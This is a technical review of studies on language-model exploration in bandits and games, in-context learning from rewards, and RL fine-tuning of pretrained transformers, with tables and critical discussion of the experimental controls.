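The five arms come from *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024). The researchers described the arms as buttons to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a chat version of Llama 2, listed the past presses and rewards, and asked for the next press. GPT-4 did best. In some runs it quickly found the best arm and stayed with it, but in the rest it abandoned that arm after a few presses. With a basic prompt that didn't ask for reasoning, GPT-4 abandoned the best arm in more than 60% of its 500-step runs. The researchers call this a suffix failure. Running longer doesn't fix it, because an agent that never presses an arm gets no new evidence about it.

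In short runs, total reward does not reliably show whether a model explores too little. Over 100 steps, GPT-4 with the basic prompt had a higher median reward than UCB, even though in five of its ten runs it never pressed the best arm after step 50. The lucky runs had settled on the best arm early, while UCB was still giving up reward to explore. When the researchers asked GPT-4 for a probability for each arm instead of a single choice, it had the opposite problem and kept spreading its presses almost evenly.

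Only GPT-4 explored well, and only with one prompt, which included a hint to explore, a request for step-by-step reasoning, and each arm's number of presses and average reward in place of the list of past rounds. In 40 runs of 200 steps, about one (3%) had a suffix failure, compared with about five (12%) when GPT-4 read the raw list. With so few failures, the size of the benefit is uncertain. GPT-4 could evidently explore when other code summarised the past rounds, but such summaries are hard to provide in a larger environment, where an agent may meet each situation too few times for averages to be informative.

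### Greediness and frequency bias in Gemma 2

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026) investigated why models fail by testing the instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. In the main test, a model chooses among ten coloured buttons 50 times. Each press gives the button's average reward plus random noise, and the averages are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The prompt contains the earlier presses and rewards and an instruction to reason briefly before choosing.

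Action coverage is the share of arms that the agent has pressed at least once:

$$C_t=\frac{|\{a:N_t(a)>0\}|}{K}.$$

Averaged over 64 bandits, the 2B model tried 40% of the arms and the two larger models tried 65%. Without written reasoning, all three tried only about 25%. Coverage stopped rising after about ten presses and stayed flat when the researchers extended the test to 100, so the models did not simply run out of time. They kept pressing the best of the few arms they had tried, which Schmied and colleagues call greediness.

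The wording of the task also affects how much the models explore. When the arms were labelled with numbers instead of colours, the 27B Gemma model tried almost 90% of them. Other model families were greedy too. With 20 coloured arms, the largest Gemma models tried 45% of them, the best Llama 3 model 65% and the best Qwen 2.5 model 35%.

A model that tries an average of 6.5 arms out of ten misses the best one about 35% of the time, if its choice of arms is unrelated to their rewards. The best of ten arms gives an average reward of 1.54, and the best of six or seven gives about 1.31. Even if the model then always pressed the best arm it had tried, it would lose about 0.23 per press, or 9 points over 40 presses. The true loss is probably smaller, because a model that keeps looking while its first arms give low rewards will tend to stop after finding a good one.

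Exploring the remaining arms also loses points. An average arm yields 0, so each extra try loses about 1.3 points compared with the best arm found so far. Trying the three or four missing arms once each would use up half of the possible gain, and one try may not be enough to judge an arm because rewards are noisy. Greediness therefore loses a moderate number of points over 50 presses and many more in longer runs.

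To test for frequency bias, the researchers separated how often an arm appears in the history from how much reward it gives. They generated short histories of random presses, repeated the last press up to 100 times, and recorded the model's probabilities for the next one. The 2B model favoured the repeated arm in 96% of cases, even though another arm had given higher rewards, and it became more certain with more repetitions. The 27B model favoured the repeated arm in only 14% of cases and became less certain with repetition, mostly choosing greedily instead.

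### Right values, wrong button

The knowing-doing gap is the difference between working out the right action and taking it. To measure it, Schmied and colleagues told the 27B model to write down the UCB algorithm, compute every button's value and act on the result. They counted its reasoning as correct if it gave the highest value to the right button. They classed its action as optimal if the button it pressed had the highest value, and as greedy if that button had the highest value only among those already tried.

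The model's reasoning was reportedly correct in 87% of cases, although the detailed breakdown adds up to 90%. When its reasoning was correct, the model chose the greedy action 64% of the time and the optimal action only 24%.

In one published example, the model had pressed blue four times, green seven times and the other buttons never. It computed values of 1.17 for blue, 1.47 for green and infinity for the rest, which it said it would explore later. It then wrote that green had the highest value and pressed green.

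This suggests interpreting the gap more narrowly. UCB always picks untried arms first, so until every arm has been tried, the test counts pressing a familiar one as a failure to act on knowledge. It therefore partly measures the same tendency to avoid new arms as the coverage test, although Schmied and colleagues describe the failures as independent. It is also debatable whether a model knows what to do if it writes "infinity" and then names 1.47 as the highest value. But explicit instructions to prefer untried arms made little difference, so the result was not due to a vague prompt.

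Another experiment points to exploration as the main weakness. When the harness tried every arm once before the model took over, regret fell sharply at all three model sizes. In the preprint, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) reported that the 27B model then came close to UCB, so it could use information about the arms but did too little to obtain it.

### When a predictor treats its own action as evidence

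One proposed cause arises in pretraining. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) showed in *Shaking the foundations* that a model that correctly predicts an expert's actions can make mistakes when it acts in the expert's place.

In the simplest case, one box holds a prize and another holds a frog, and each arrangement is equally likely. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of these games, which show the expert's choice and its result but not what the expert knew. It correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and that the opened box always contains the prize.

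Now the model has to choose. It has no idea where the prize is, so it follows its prediction and picks a box at random, say box 1. If it then treats this choice as it would treat an expert's choice, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\theta=1\mid a=1)=\frac{1\times\frac12}{1\times\frac12+0\times\frac12}=1,$$

where $\theta$ is the box with the prize and $a$ is the opened box. The model becomes certain that it was right before it has looked inside. But a random choice contains no information about the prize, so the correct belief is still one half. In the notation of causal inference, $P(\theta=1\mid \mathrm{do}(a=1))=\frac12$, where "do" marks an action that the agent itself has set. To get this answer, the model must leave out the probability that an informed expert would have chosen box 1, and learn only from what the box turns out to contain.

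The error does more damage when the agent has to choose again. Ortega and colleagues simulated a bandit with five arms, in which the best arm pays 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert presses the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the imitator presses arm 3 and gets nothing. The correct belief that arm 3 is the best falls from 20% to

$$\frac{0.25}{0.25+4\times0.75}\approx 8\%.$$

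The imitator also counts its own press as a sign of expert knowledge, and its belief rises to

$$\frac{0.6\times0.25}{0.6\times0.25+4\times0.1\times0.75}\approx 33\%.$$

The failure has made the imitator more confident and more likely to press arm 3 again. In one simulated run, it pressed arm 3 on 19 of 20 steps, although that arm gave a reward only five times, and it never tried the best arm. When the researchers removed the error, the imitator was mostly pressing the best arm by the end of all three runs.

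This explanation fits the 2B model's frequency bias well. People often have reasons for their actions that they don't write down, so a repeated action in pretraining data is often a sign that the action works. A model that reads its own history this way will give too much weight to repetition and too little to poor rewards. Schmied and colleagues also suspect that supervised pretraining is the cause, because small models trained by imitation show a similar copying bias elsewhere.

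The theory fits the 27B model less well. That model also learned by prediction, and Ortega and colleagues argue that neither a larger model nor more data removes the error while the expert has hidden information. The 27B model may have inferred from the prompt that the player was a bandit algorithm with no inside knowledge. The theory would then predict no error, and the model's greediness would need another explanation. The theory does predict some early commitment, because a single rewarded press would raise the imitator's belief in arm 3 to 82% when it should be 43%. But such an imitator should also become more certain with repetition, and the 27B model became less certain.

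A simpler explanation for the 2B model is that a weak predictor may continue repetitive text by repeating it, without inferring anything about an expert. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by keeping the history the same and changing only whether the prompt attributes it to an informed player or to a random number generator.

### What RL fine-tuning repaired

Schmied and colleagues then trained the 2B and 9B models on the rewards the models earned from their own button presses, reinforcing both the written reasoning and the action. They trained on a pool of 512 bandits and tested on different ones.

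The 2B model's regret fell, and its coverage of ten arms rose by 12 percentage points after an initial drop. It favoured the repeated arm in 67% of cases, down from 96%. For histories with at most ten repetitions, this share fell from 70% to 35%, but the bias remained strong after many repetitions.

The researchers also write that fine-tuning narrowed the knowing-doing gap. However, they measured this gap only in the 27B model, because the smaller ones struggled to compute the UCB values, and they report no measurement after fine-tuning. It therefore remains unclear whether RL fixes this failure.

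For the 9B model, the main text reports lower regret after tuning, but the untuned model did better in one comparison in the appendix. The researchers suggest that the tuned model explored more and that 50 presses were too few for the extra exploration to improve its results. Similarly, the untuned 9B and 27B models beat UCB on 20 arms, where UCB uses 20 of its 50 presses to try each arm once.

Fine-tuning worked better when it directly rewarded exploration. A 1-point bonus for each new arm tried raised the 2B model's coverage from 50% to 70%. Doubling the token limit for reasoning from 256 to 512 let it match the tuned 9B model. Without written reasoning, the 2B model barely matched its untuned version with reasoning, even after RL.

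RL improved play in tic-tac-toe as well as in bandits. With a win scored as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, it raised the 2B model's average score against a random opponent from 0.15 to 0.75. Against a strong search program, the model went from losing nearly every game to an average score of 0. These results required listing the legal moves in the prompt. Without that list, the average score against the random opponent was only 0.45.

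Imitating a good explorer worked better than RL in the bandits. After SFT on 32,000 episodes played by UCB, the model's regret was close to UCB's own. This is consistent with Ortega and colleagues, because UCB bases its choices on presses and rewards that also appear in the prompt, so there is no hidden information for the model to misread. But the method requires an algorithm that already explores well, which is rarely available for environments more complicated than a bandit.

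### Newer models with larger search spaces

More recent models show similar habits. *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses three search tasks in which an easy early success can draw the model away from a better solution. In the first, the model looks for the highest point of a hidden curve with seven low hills and one tall, narrow peak. In the second, it searches a tree in which some branches give high rewards early and then level off, while others start low and end high. In the third, it sets 15 true-or-false variables to satisfy hidden conditions, most of which are copies of a single condition that depends on four variables.

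The score is the best value found, as a share of the maximum. With 48 queries, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini at minimal reasoning effort did worse than programs only a few lines long.

| Task | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini | Simple program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden curve | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| Tree | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Hidden conditions | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

When GPT-5 mini's reasoning effort was raised to medium, its scores fell to 0.58, 0.54 and 0.66. Comparing the models with the programs is somewhat unfair, because the researchers wrote the programs with the traps in mind. On the curve, for example, the program spreads 80% of its queries over the whole range, which is a good strategy if one knows there may be a narrow peak.

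A second experiment avoids this difficulty by comparing each model with itself. The researchers split the 48 queries into four separate runs of 12 and kept the best result. A single run could make the same 48 queries, so splitting cannot help an agent that already searches as well as possible. Yet splitting raised GPT-5's score on the tree from 0.63 to 0.94. Each new run starts without the earlier choices in its prompt, which helps a model that tends to stick with its first idea. The benefit varied by task, and GPT-5's score on the hidden conditions fell from 0.78 to 0.76.

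### Agents that pass over the answer

In these search tasks, the model failed to find the information it needed. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, tested what agents do when they find it. They placed the complete solution to each task where the agent was likely to come across it. In Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Verified, two benchmarks of computer and programming tasks, the solution was a file in the working folder. In AppWorld, where agents use simulated apps to do everyday jobs such as managing email, the help text listed a command that "returns the complete solution to this task".

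| Benchmark | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it opened or used the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | Over 90% | Under 7% |

The ranges cover three models, of which OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was the most extreme. The AppWorld command appeared in 97.5% of its runs, but the model used it in 0.5%.

An agent might have good reasons to ignore the solution, such as suspecting a trap or regarding its use as cheating. Engländer and colleagues had a language model classify the reasoning in runs that ignored the solution. It found no case of suspicion, and the reasoning typically did not mention the solution at all. Training could still have discouraged copying without the agents writing anything about it. But when gpt-oss-120b saw the solution file in Terminal-Bench, it opened the file in 18% of runs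 at low reasoning effort and 46% at high effort. If the model were deliberately avoiding the solution, we would not expect more reasoning to increase that rate, though in AppWorld the rate stayed near zero at every effort level.

These agents seem not to have reasoned about the information at all, whereas Gemma 2 wrote down the right values and then drew the wrong conclusion. When the researchers put the solution in the user's prompt or in the agent's first reasoning step, the agents used it much more often.

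Habits from training may be part of the cause. With a dedicated file-editing tool, agents solved more programming tasks but were less likely to open a solution they had seen, perhaps because they went straight to editing. On AppWorld with the solutions in place, a version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning fine-tuned on AppWorld tasks solved 44.2% of tasks on a single attempt, against 34.5% for a version fine-tuned on a broader range of terminal tasks. With ten attempts at each task, the broader version solved more of them at least once, 69.0% against 65.8%. Narrow training had improved the average attempt but made the attempts less varied.

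### Rewarding exploration during training

RL on task success can also narrow exploration. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, placed agents in three text worlds with no task and gave them up to 100 steps to look around. They measured how much of a prepared list each agent discovered, including places, objects and their possible uses. Qwen3-4B discovered 28.5% of the list before RL on ordinary tasks and 18.8% afterwards. Qwen2.5-7B's share fell from 22.2% to 12.6%.

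In the bandits, by contrast, RL increased coverage. The difference probably comes from what each environment rewards. The best arm changes from one bandit to the next, so exploring helps within the episode. In a household game, an agent can often succeed by learning where objects usually are, and looking around mostly uses up steps. The test was also unfamiliar to the models trained on tasks, because they had always been given a goal in training.

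To address this, Ye and colleagues mixed task training with exploration training in a five-to-one ratio. The exploration training rewarded the model for the share of the list it discovered. They tested each model on tasks directly, and also after a separate exploration phase whose findings were summarized in the prompt. The table gives average success rates over the three worlds.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, direct | Qwen2.5-7B, exploring first | Qwen3-4B, direct | Qwen3-4B, exploring first |
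|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9% | 24.2% | 23.4% | 21.2% |
| Tasks only | 68.4% | 67.4% | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Tasks and exploration | 70.9% | 73.1% | 77.2% | 79.5% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary task training. Exploration training added about 3 points when the models went straight to the task, and about 6 when they explored first. Exploring first slightly hurt models without exploration training, because their shallow exploration filled the prompt with notes of little use. In unsuccessful episodes, the mixed training cut the rate of repeated actions from 63% to 25% and raised the error recovery rate from zero to 20%. Mixed training requires developers to list the things worth discovering in each training environment, although the agent doesn't need a list afterwards.

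### How far the findings apply to stronger models

Most of the models in these studies are small or have since been overtaken.

| Study | Open-weight models | Commercial models |
|---|---|---|
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Llama 2 13B | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 |
| Schmied and colleagues | Gemma 2 (2B to 27B), Llama 3 (3B to 70B), Qwen 2.5 (3B to 32B) | – |
| JafariRaviz and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 |
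| Engländer and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7, Command A Reasoning | – |
| Ye and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.5 |

Much stronger models can explore far more. In the text worlds of Ye and colleagues, the small open models discovered between 22% and 31% of the list without further training, GPT-4.1 discovered 49%, and Claude Opus 4.5 discovered 89.5%. Claude's notes also raised Qwen3-4B's success rate by 8.6 points. Not all language models explore poorly, therefore, although this comparison cannot separate the effect of size from that of agent training.

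In ARC-AGI-3, a different test of exploration, the best of the stronger models available by late 2026 worked out unfamiliar games with few wasted actions. The games' rules are deterministic, so a single try can show what a key does in a given situation, whereas a noisy bandit arm may need several tries before its average becomes clear. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that even GPT-4 did well with little exploration when the best arm stood out, and that its failures appeared when the arms were harder to tell apart.

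## Whether a model improves from reward while its weights stay fixed

Testing whether a chat model improves in context, when the prompt contains its earlier attempts and their rewards, requires many episodes in the same environment. It also requires a few controls, because scores can rise for reasons unrelated to reward.

### How to test for improvement

*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) formally defines the procedure. The environment resets each episode, but its rules and rewards stay the same. The model keeps the transcript of all earlier episodes in its context, though in longer environments it may keep its own notes instead.

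Higher scores in later episodes may be luck. A model that plays the room with the key twenty times may eventually find the right route by chance, and a chart of its best result so far can never go down. The basic control is a model that gets the same number of attempts but does not see its earlier episodes.

History can also help without reward playing any part. A model that walks to the exit and reads that it is locked can fetch the key next time without looking at its score. To isolate the effect of reward, researchers keep the earlier episodes but remove the reward numbers, replace them with random ones, or flip them so that the worst attempt appears to be the best. If $G$ is the return of the next episode, $C$ the true history and $\tilde C$ the same history with altered rewards, the two effects are

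$$\Delta_{\text{history}}=\mathbb{E}[G\mid C]-\mathbb{E}[G\mid\varnothing],\qquad \Delta_{\text{reward}}=\mathbb{E}[G\mid C]-\mathbb{E}[G\mid\tilde C].$$

A comparison of true and false rewards should give both agents the same stored episodes. If each agent builds its own history, the one with false rewards may also collect fewer successes to copy, which would exaggerate the effect of reward.

Finally, a harness can rename the actions, so that "up" becomes "action 7". The model then cannot rely on what the words mean and has to work out what each action does from the results.

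### PARL on three classical tasks

Menchaca Resendiz and Klinger (2025), in *PARL*, ran such a test on GPT-4o with three small tasks common in RL research. The prompt starts with the goal, available actions, state format and possible rewards. After each step, the harness adds a line with the action, new state and reward. They let this record grow for 100 episodes, then tested the model on 100 more, discarding each test episode once it ended. For comparison, they trained small networks with three classical RL algorithms (PPO, DQN and A2C) on about a thousand times as many episodes.

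In Blackjack, the agent draws cards or stops, and a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. In Frozen Lake, it crosses a four-by-four grid with holes in the ice and scores 1 if it reaches the goal. In Taxi, it picks up a passenger and drives them to a destination. A delivery earns 20 points, an ordinary step loses 1, and an illegal pick-up or drop-off loses 10.

| Agent | Blackjack | Frozen Lake | Taxi |
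|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, full history | 0.20 | 0.66 | −696.6 |
| GPT-4o, random rewards | −0.12 | 0 | −807.5 |
| GPT-4o, no history | −0.07 | 0 | −568.9 |
| PPO | 0.04 | 0.67 | −100 |
| DQN | −0.04 | 0.61 | −100 |
| A2C | −0.02 | 0.62 | −100 |

GPT-4o's lead in Blackjack is probably luck. Each average has a standard error of about 0.09, and since the dealer has an edge, no strategy for drawing and stopping should average above zero in the long run.

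Frozen Lake is better evidence of learning. GPT-4o succeeded 66% of the time with a history, but without one it never reached the goal, and its episodes lasted little more than three moves. With the history, it repeated a failing route for a while, then found one that worked and kept using it without looking for a better one. A model that only copied its first success would behave the same way. The control with random rewards can't rule this out, because the agent in that control built its own history and never had a success to copy.

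It is also doubtful that GPT-4o matched the classical agents on this task, because it was probably playing on easier ice. Its episodes averaged 6.4 moves, while theirs averaged about 35. The shortest route takes six moves, and on the standard slippery ice, where the agent often slides sideways, even a perfect player could finish in six moves less than 9% of the time.

No agent delivered a passenger in Taxi. The classical agents learned to drive around harmlessly for all 100 steps. Judging by its score, GPT-4o made about 66 illegal pick-ups or drop-offs in its 100 actions, compared with about 52 when it had no history. More experience made it worse, and Menchaca Resendiz and Klinger suspect that the long record acted as noise.

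These results also depended on a script in the harness that turned the environments' numeric states into phrases such as "row 1, column 2". When GPT-4o had to decode the numbers itself, its average reward in Frozen Lake reached only 0.55 during training, compared with 1 with the script.

### Learning from right and wrong answers

*LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024) used simpler episodes but many more of them. In one task, the model reads a message from a bank customer and assigns it to one of 77 categories. The model receives feedback on whether it was right but never sees the correct category. Over 10,000 messages, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on separate test messages rose from 6.2% to 72.2%.

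When the researchers removed or inverted the feedback, the gains almost disappeared. When they replaced the category names with meaningless labels, Llama 3.1 8B still rose from 0.8% to 27.6% on a task with 150 categories, but it did not improve without feedback. The model could not have learned from pretraining which label belonged to which category, so this is strong evidence that it learned from reward.

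But the models learned very little unless the harness left their wrong answers out of the prompt. The most stable method kept only correct answers and put a random tenth of them into each new prompt, which varied the model's guesses and so helped it explore. In effect, the model learned from worked examples that it had found by guessing and the harness had checked, whereas policy-gradient methods also learn from bad episodes.

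A wrong answer carries less information in this task because it rules out only one of 77 categories, while a right answer identifies the correct one. That explains why failures would help little, but not why they spoiled the learning from successes. Monea and colleagues suggest that models may need to reason explicitly about mistakes to learn from them, which their set-up did not allow.

### Whether the model uses the reward or copies the attempt

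*Reward Is Enough* extends the method to longer tasks. The prompt contains all earlier attempts, with a number labelled "Reward" after each attempt or each step within it. In the main version, the model is told alternately to try something completely different and to beat the earlier rewards.

One task was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4.1 generated its own rewards by estimating after each step whether 24 was still reachable. It solved 90% of the problems within 50 attempts, compared with 49% for independent attempts, in which it could not see its earlier ones. It did clearly worse without rewards, even when asked for different answers, so variety alone does not explain the gain. In ScienceWorld, a text game of school science experiments, GPT-4.1 mini's best returns averaged 88 out of 100, compared with 75 for independent attempts.

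In another experiment, GPT-4.1 mini tried to write the abstracts of 30 papers given only their titles. The papers came out after its training cutoff, so it could not have memorised the abstracts. The reward measured how much of the real abstract's wording appeared in the model's version. After 200 rounds the score reached 0.59, while the best of 1,024 independent attempts reached 0.44. The measure does not penalise length, so the model may have improved partly by learning to write more, but it would have had to learn that from the reward too.

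Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, reached a more sceptical conclusion. They had Qwen-3.5-9B attempt programming problems and ScienceWorld tasks repeatedly, with true, flipped, random or no rewards in its prompt. All four versions beat independent attempts by similar amounts. Flipping the rewards slightly reduced performance on the programming problems.

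They then gave six models identical stored attempts at programming problems and changed only the rewards. Of 360 combinations of model and problem, 147 improved with the true rewards, but in only 14 did the true rewards beat both the random and the flipped ones. This count is rough because ties probably lowered it. Without ties, the true rewards would beat both others in about a third of the improved cases by chance, even if rewards had no effect. Ties could occur, for example, where any set of attempts was enough to solve the problem.

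Their measurements of copying are more informative. When Qwen saw no history, 16.3% of its programs still matched one of ten stored attempts. Showing it the attempts without rewards raised this to 34.3%. The worst attempt's share of outputs rose from 0.7% to 3.1%, and adding its true low reward reduced that only to 2.5%. An explicit instruction not to repeat failures made almost no difference. For the best attempt, adding the true reward raised its share from 1.8% to 3.0%, a larger increase than showing the attempt alone had produced. So Qwen did respond to reward, but a low reward was not enough to undo the effect of seeing a bad attempt. Just moving the best attempt to the end of the prompt raised its share to 13.2%.

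The results probably differ from those of Monea and colleagues because the reward adds more information in some tasks than in others. A model matching customer messages to arbitrary labels needs the feedback, because neither the message nor the label contains a clue as to whether they belong together. But a model that can write a program can often see what is wrong with it, so its earlier attempts are useful whatever their scores. Lack of reasoning may also have contributed, since Kwon and colleagues told the models to reply with only an action or only code. However, GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini reasoned privately before answering and were no more sensitive to reward.

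### Ten or thirty games of Earthborne Rangers

Most of these tasks take a model seconds or minutes. The research organisation Epoch AI wanted a test closer to learning a job, so it chose Earthborne Rangers, a board game in which a player explores a wilderness and pursues objectives over several in-game days. The game is obscure, so memorised strategies should not decide the result, and it consists almost entirely of cards, so weak image recognition should not either. The benchmark covers the first five days of the campaign, which take an experienced player two to four hours.

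Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) had models play a segment of a board game 10 or 30 times. The models had the rulebook, a card database and a map, and Epoch encouraged them to take notes. Only the last 20% of the games counted, so the models could use the earlier ones for practice. An expert had completed 20 of the 21 objectives. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stayed far below that and did no better at the end of 30 games than at the start.

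Much of the problem was fatigue. In this game, harm removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. The expert lost about 0.6 cards a round this way, while random play loses 3.5. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both lost 2.1, so their days lasted about 8 rounds, compared with 15 for the expert. The models also practised poorly. They tried few of the 32 basic deck types, although a strong deck may be able to score twice as much as a weak one. Gemini ended games 21 to 24 as quickly as it could to reach the ones that counted.

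Epoch later added a better control, which compares the better of a model's last two games in a run of ten with the better game in a separate run of only two, where the model knows that both count. Taking the better of two games favours both runs equally, so the difference measures the benefit of practice. It doesn't isolate the effect of reward, because a model can also learn from what it sees during play.

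On this measure, scores were at or below zero in July but have since risen. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that by October, practice had gained Claude Opus 5.5 five objectives in one setting and other leading models two or three. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* lists Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 (released in November) as the first models to improve substantially over ten games. Ou doesn't list Opus 5.5, perhaps because its gain came from a non-standard setting.

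The human figures come from 13 people who played under similar conditions in July and August. Epoch measured their learning by comparing their first two games with their scored ones. Since the first two games did not count, people may have tried less hard in them, which would exaggerate how much they learned.

A high score alone doesn't demonstrate learning. Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page reports that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in over half its attempts, each time because of one overpowered card. Earlier models had used the card without discovering all it could do, and the best human player had relied on it too. Epoch has since banned the card because it let players skip most of the difficulties the benchmark was meant to test.

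### Why repeated play did not help the earlier models

Models now work out the rules of an unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 game within a single run. This seems to conflict with the July result mostly because those models are newer. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, which did not improve at the board game Earthborne Rangers, also scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 with the official harness. The first model that clearly benefited from practice at Earthborne Rangers also came later.

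However, the games require different things of the player. An ARC-AGI-3 level can take a few dozen moves, and finishing it confirms that the player has understood something. In Earthborne Rangers, the prompt does not list the 21 objectives, and the player has to remember a useful lesson through hours of further play.

The size of the context window was not what limited most models. The harness summarises the conversation several times per game, and only the notes reliably preserve details. When Epoch let models keep far more text before each summary, GPT-5.5 did worse by almost three objectives, and Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 by a little under one. Only Claude Fable 5 improved, by two and a half. GPT-4o's extra errors in Taxi also suggest that a longer record can hurt performance.

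There is more evidence that poor notes limited the agents' improvement. Generality Labs, which audited the benchmark for Epoch, found that agents left contradictions in their notes and recorded anecdotes instead of long-term strategy. Scores rose by 2 to 3.5 objectives when Epoch gave the agents a guide with an expert's advice, and a later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more. Epoch has also seen more capable models take better notes and learn more from practice, although these models differ in many other ways. Even with the first guide, all three models scored far below the expert, so they must also have had trouble acting on good advice.

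Credit assignment, or working out which decisions caused a result, is plausibly difficult with decks. A player chooses a deck once per game and sees the outcome hours later, mixed with the effects of everything else. Ten games provide very little evidence about 32 types of deck, and the models' greediness reduced it further. But fatigue is visible immediately, and the July models did not learn to avoid that either. Monea and colleagues' models got feedback right after each answer and still could not learn from their mistakes.

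## Choosing the starting model and which parts of it to train

Many of the models in the previous section gained little from seeing rewards in their prompts. The alternative is to train a model on the rewards. A developer then has to choose a starting model and decide which of its weights to change.

A common claim is that fine-tuning produces an ordinary RL agent that works on a foundation model's latent representation. A foundation model is a large model, such as a language model, that developers can adapt to many uses. Its input layer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). Its body, a stack of layers called transformer blocks, repeatedly updates each vector using the vectors of earlier tokens. Its output layer turns the last vector into a probability for every possible next token. The latent representation is the set of vectors inside the body. If the claim is right, these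 vectors already summarise a situation well, and the agent only has to learn which action suits which summary. A pretrained body should then do better than one with random weights, and leaving it unchanged during RL should do little harm.

### Four ways to use a pretrained model

The method closest to the claim freezes the body and trains only small layers at either end. The policy is then

$$\pi(a_t\mid g,o_1,\dots,o_t)=D_\omega\Big(\psi\big(E(g),V_\phi(o_1),\dots,V_\phi(o_t)\big)\Big),$$

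where $g$ is the instruction, $E$ is the model's own input layer, and $V_\phi$ turns each observation $o$ into a vector of the size that the body $\psi$ accepts. $D_\omega$ turns the body's output into a probability for each available action. RL changes only $\phi$ and $\omega$. The observations can be images or sensor readings, and the agent cannot choose an action that isn't on the list.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lets the body change slightly. It keeps a weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that $W=W_0+BA$. If $W_0$ has 768 rows and 768 columns, $B$ might have 16 columns and $A$ 16 rows. Training then adjusts about 25,000 numbers instead of 590,000.

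Full fine-tuning changes all the weights, so the model can adapt the most to the environment but can also lose the most of what it learned in pretraining. A developer can instead use the language model's judgments as rewards to train a separate policy network, which is usually much smaller.

### Pretrained and random weights

The first experiments, from 2021 to 2023, used small models and mostly tasks without any language. *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* (Lu, Abbeel and colleagues, 2021) trained about 0.1% of the weights of GPT-2, an early OpenAI base model, and froze the rest. The model learned to classify images, protein sequences and strings of bits. These tasks involved no actions or rewards. It classified 68.2% of small colour photographs correctly, compared with 61.7% when the frozen weights were random. Some of the benefit did not depend on language. On handwritten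 digits, a model whose frozen weights had been pretrained only to recall strings of bits reached 97.8%, compared with 98.0% for GPT-2 and 91.7% for random weights.

Reid, Yamada and Gu (2022), in *Can Wikipedia Help Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, applied the idea to offline RL, in which an agent learns from recorded episodes without acting during training. They used a method called the Decision Transformer, which describes each step $t$ of an episode by three items,

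$$(G_t,\,s_t,\,a_t)\quad\text{with}\quad G_t=r_t+r_{t+1}+\dots+r_N,$$

where $s_t$ is the state, $a_t$ is the action and $G_t$ is the reward still to come before the episode ends at step $N$. The network reads these items in order and learns to predict the recorded actions. To get good play from it, the user sets $G_1$ to a high value, and the network chooses actions like those that preceded high returns in the recordings.

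The main tasks were to make simulated bodies hop, run and walk. On a scale where random play scores 0 and an expert 100, the average was 74.7 without pretraining, 78.3 after pretraining on Wikipedia and 80.1 when starting from GPT-2. Fine-tuning the pretrained models took a fifth to a half as long as training without pretraining. But freezing all but the end layers of the Wikipedia model lowered its scores by 19% to 39%, which is evidence against reusing the pretrained representation unchanged and training only new end layers.

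GPT-2 was much larger than the network without pretraining, so its higher score might partly reflect its size. *On the Effect of Pre-training for Transformer in Different Modality* (Takagi, 2022) compared GPT-2 with a randomly initialised network of the same design. GPT-2 scored higher at hopping (79.5 versus 67.7), but the two scored about the same at running and walking.

Takagi then examined the networks' internal vectors. Fine-tuning changed GPT-2's weights relatively little but changed its vectors greatly, leaving them with less information about the states and actions than the random network's vectors. When the networks were given only the current time step, GPT-2 still scored 83.7 at hopping, while the random network failed to learn the task. Takagi concluded that GPT-2's advantage came from an ability to relate items in a sequence, which it acquired in pretraining, and not from reusing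 its representations. This explanation is tentative because the analysis mostly relies on a single training run per condition.

A later experiment gives more reason to doubt that knowledge of language was responsible. *Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) replaced Wikipedia with sequences of 100 meaningless symbols, in which each symbol's probability depended only on the one before it. Over 12 datasets with 20 runs each, the average score was 67.7 without pretraining, 69.9 after Wikipedia and 73.6 after the meaningless sequences.

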